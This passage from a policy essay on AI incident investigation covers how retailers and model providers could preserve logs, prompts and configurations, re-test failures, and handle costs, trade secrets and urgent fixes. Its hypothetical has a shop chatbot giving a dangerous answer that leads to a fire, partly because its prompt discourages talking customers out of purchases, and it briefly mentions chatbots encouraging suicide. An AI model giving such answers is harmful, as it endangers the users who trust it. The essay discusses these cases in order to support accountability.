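| Answer as the customer saw it | Yes, if it logs it | No, if the retailer's software edited it |

Until the provider retires the model, the retailer can re-test the failure by resending its saved request several hundred times, although the provider may have changed its filters or serving software since March. Once the model is retired, neither company can re-test the failure without the other's help.

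The simplest arrangement is for each company to keep what it controls. The retailer would save each request exactly as sent, the reply, and the provider's request number. The provider would save its configurations and a short record matching each request number to the configuration that handled it. This record needs no conversation text, so the provider could keep it even for customers with zero data retention. At 100 bytes per request, the records for a day of 50 million requests would take up only 5 gigabytes.

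When the customer reports the fire, the retailer would keep its log and send the provider the request number. The provider would find and preserve the configuration. Investigators could then combine the log with the configuration, run the request 200 times and change one part at a time. Suppose the bot gives the dangerous answer in 12% of runs, but in only 1% after they remove a line in the retailer's prompt that tells it to avoid discouraging a purchase. That would be good evidence that the retailer's instruction was largely responsible. If the rate stayed near 12%, the model or the way the retailer supplied the manual would be a more likely cause. Each company therefore has some reason to want the other's evidence kept.

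Real products often involve more companies. A cloud company may resell access to the model and decide which servers handle each request, and a software firm may have written the prompt for a retailer that has never seen it. The principle that each company keeps what it controls still works, but someone has to pass the notice from one company to the next. The law should also apply to the provider directly, because a small retailer is unlikely to get a preservation clause added to the provider's standard contract.

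### Costs, secrets and urgent fixes

A small shop could reasonably object that it can't afford the staff to manage preserved records. Somebody has to secure the logs, answer deletion requests and respond to holds, and their time would cost far more than storage. At 500 conversations a day of the size assumed earlier, a year's logs would cost less than $2 to store. Companies that sell ready-made bots could do most of the staff work for their customers by building the retention period and the hold into the software. It would be better to base exemptions on how dangerous a wrong answer could be than to exempt every small business, since a small clinic's chatbot can do more damage than a large shop's.

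Companies also worry about trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues report that concern about exposing intellectual property contributed to under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention. But they distinguish between the evidence a company keeps and the part of it that appears in a report. A company can preserve its weights and prompts for ten years without showing them to anyone. Its secrets are at risk only when investigators need access, and testing on the company's premises reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

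The security objection is harder to answer, because a larger archive gives thieves more to steal. Pustozerova and colleagues also describe an attacker who breaks into a critical system just to make its owner disclose confidential information in the compulsory report. Keeping the evidence sealed until someone shows a need for it would defeat most such attacks. Their list of things to record includes the authentication tokens that agents use to log in to other services. These need more careful handling, because a thief could use any that still worked. A company could record which token an agent used without storing the token itself.

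A company can preserve a faulty system without continuing to serve it. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday in April 2025, saving the old prompt would have taken seconds. OpenAI kept the main model from the Hugging Face attack after it stopped using that model. A badly written rule could still delay urgent repairs. Nobody should have to wait for an inspector before changing a chatbot that is encouraging suicide.

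Some faults are harder to copy, such as a bug that appears only on busy servers. Rules for these faults could follow the aviation rule, which lets people move wreckage to rescue the injured or protect the public, but requires them to sketch, photograph and describe its original position first if possible. An AI company could then repair the fault at once, provided it saved whatever it could without delaying the repair and recorded what it changed.

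The most serious objection is that a preservation rule may encourage companies to record less. A rule that covers only existing logs gives companies a reason to switch logging off, and engineers may stop writing candid memos if they expect a court to read them. Setting a minimum content for logs would solve the first problem, provided the penalty for never making a required log were the same as for destroying one. Candour is harder to require by law. Pustozerova and colleagues point to the EU's rules on reporting aviation incidents, which make reports compulsory, remove identifying details and protect the person reporting from punishment. Similar protection could encourage an AI engineer to report a failure early, while the logs still exist. It would not protect the company from being sued, so its lawyers might still advise everyone to write as little as possible.
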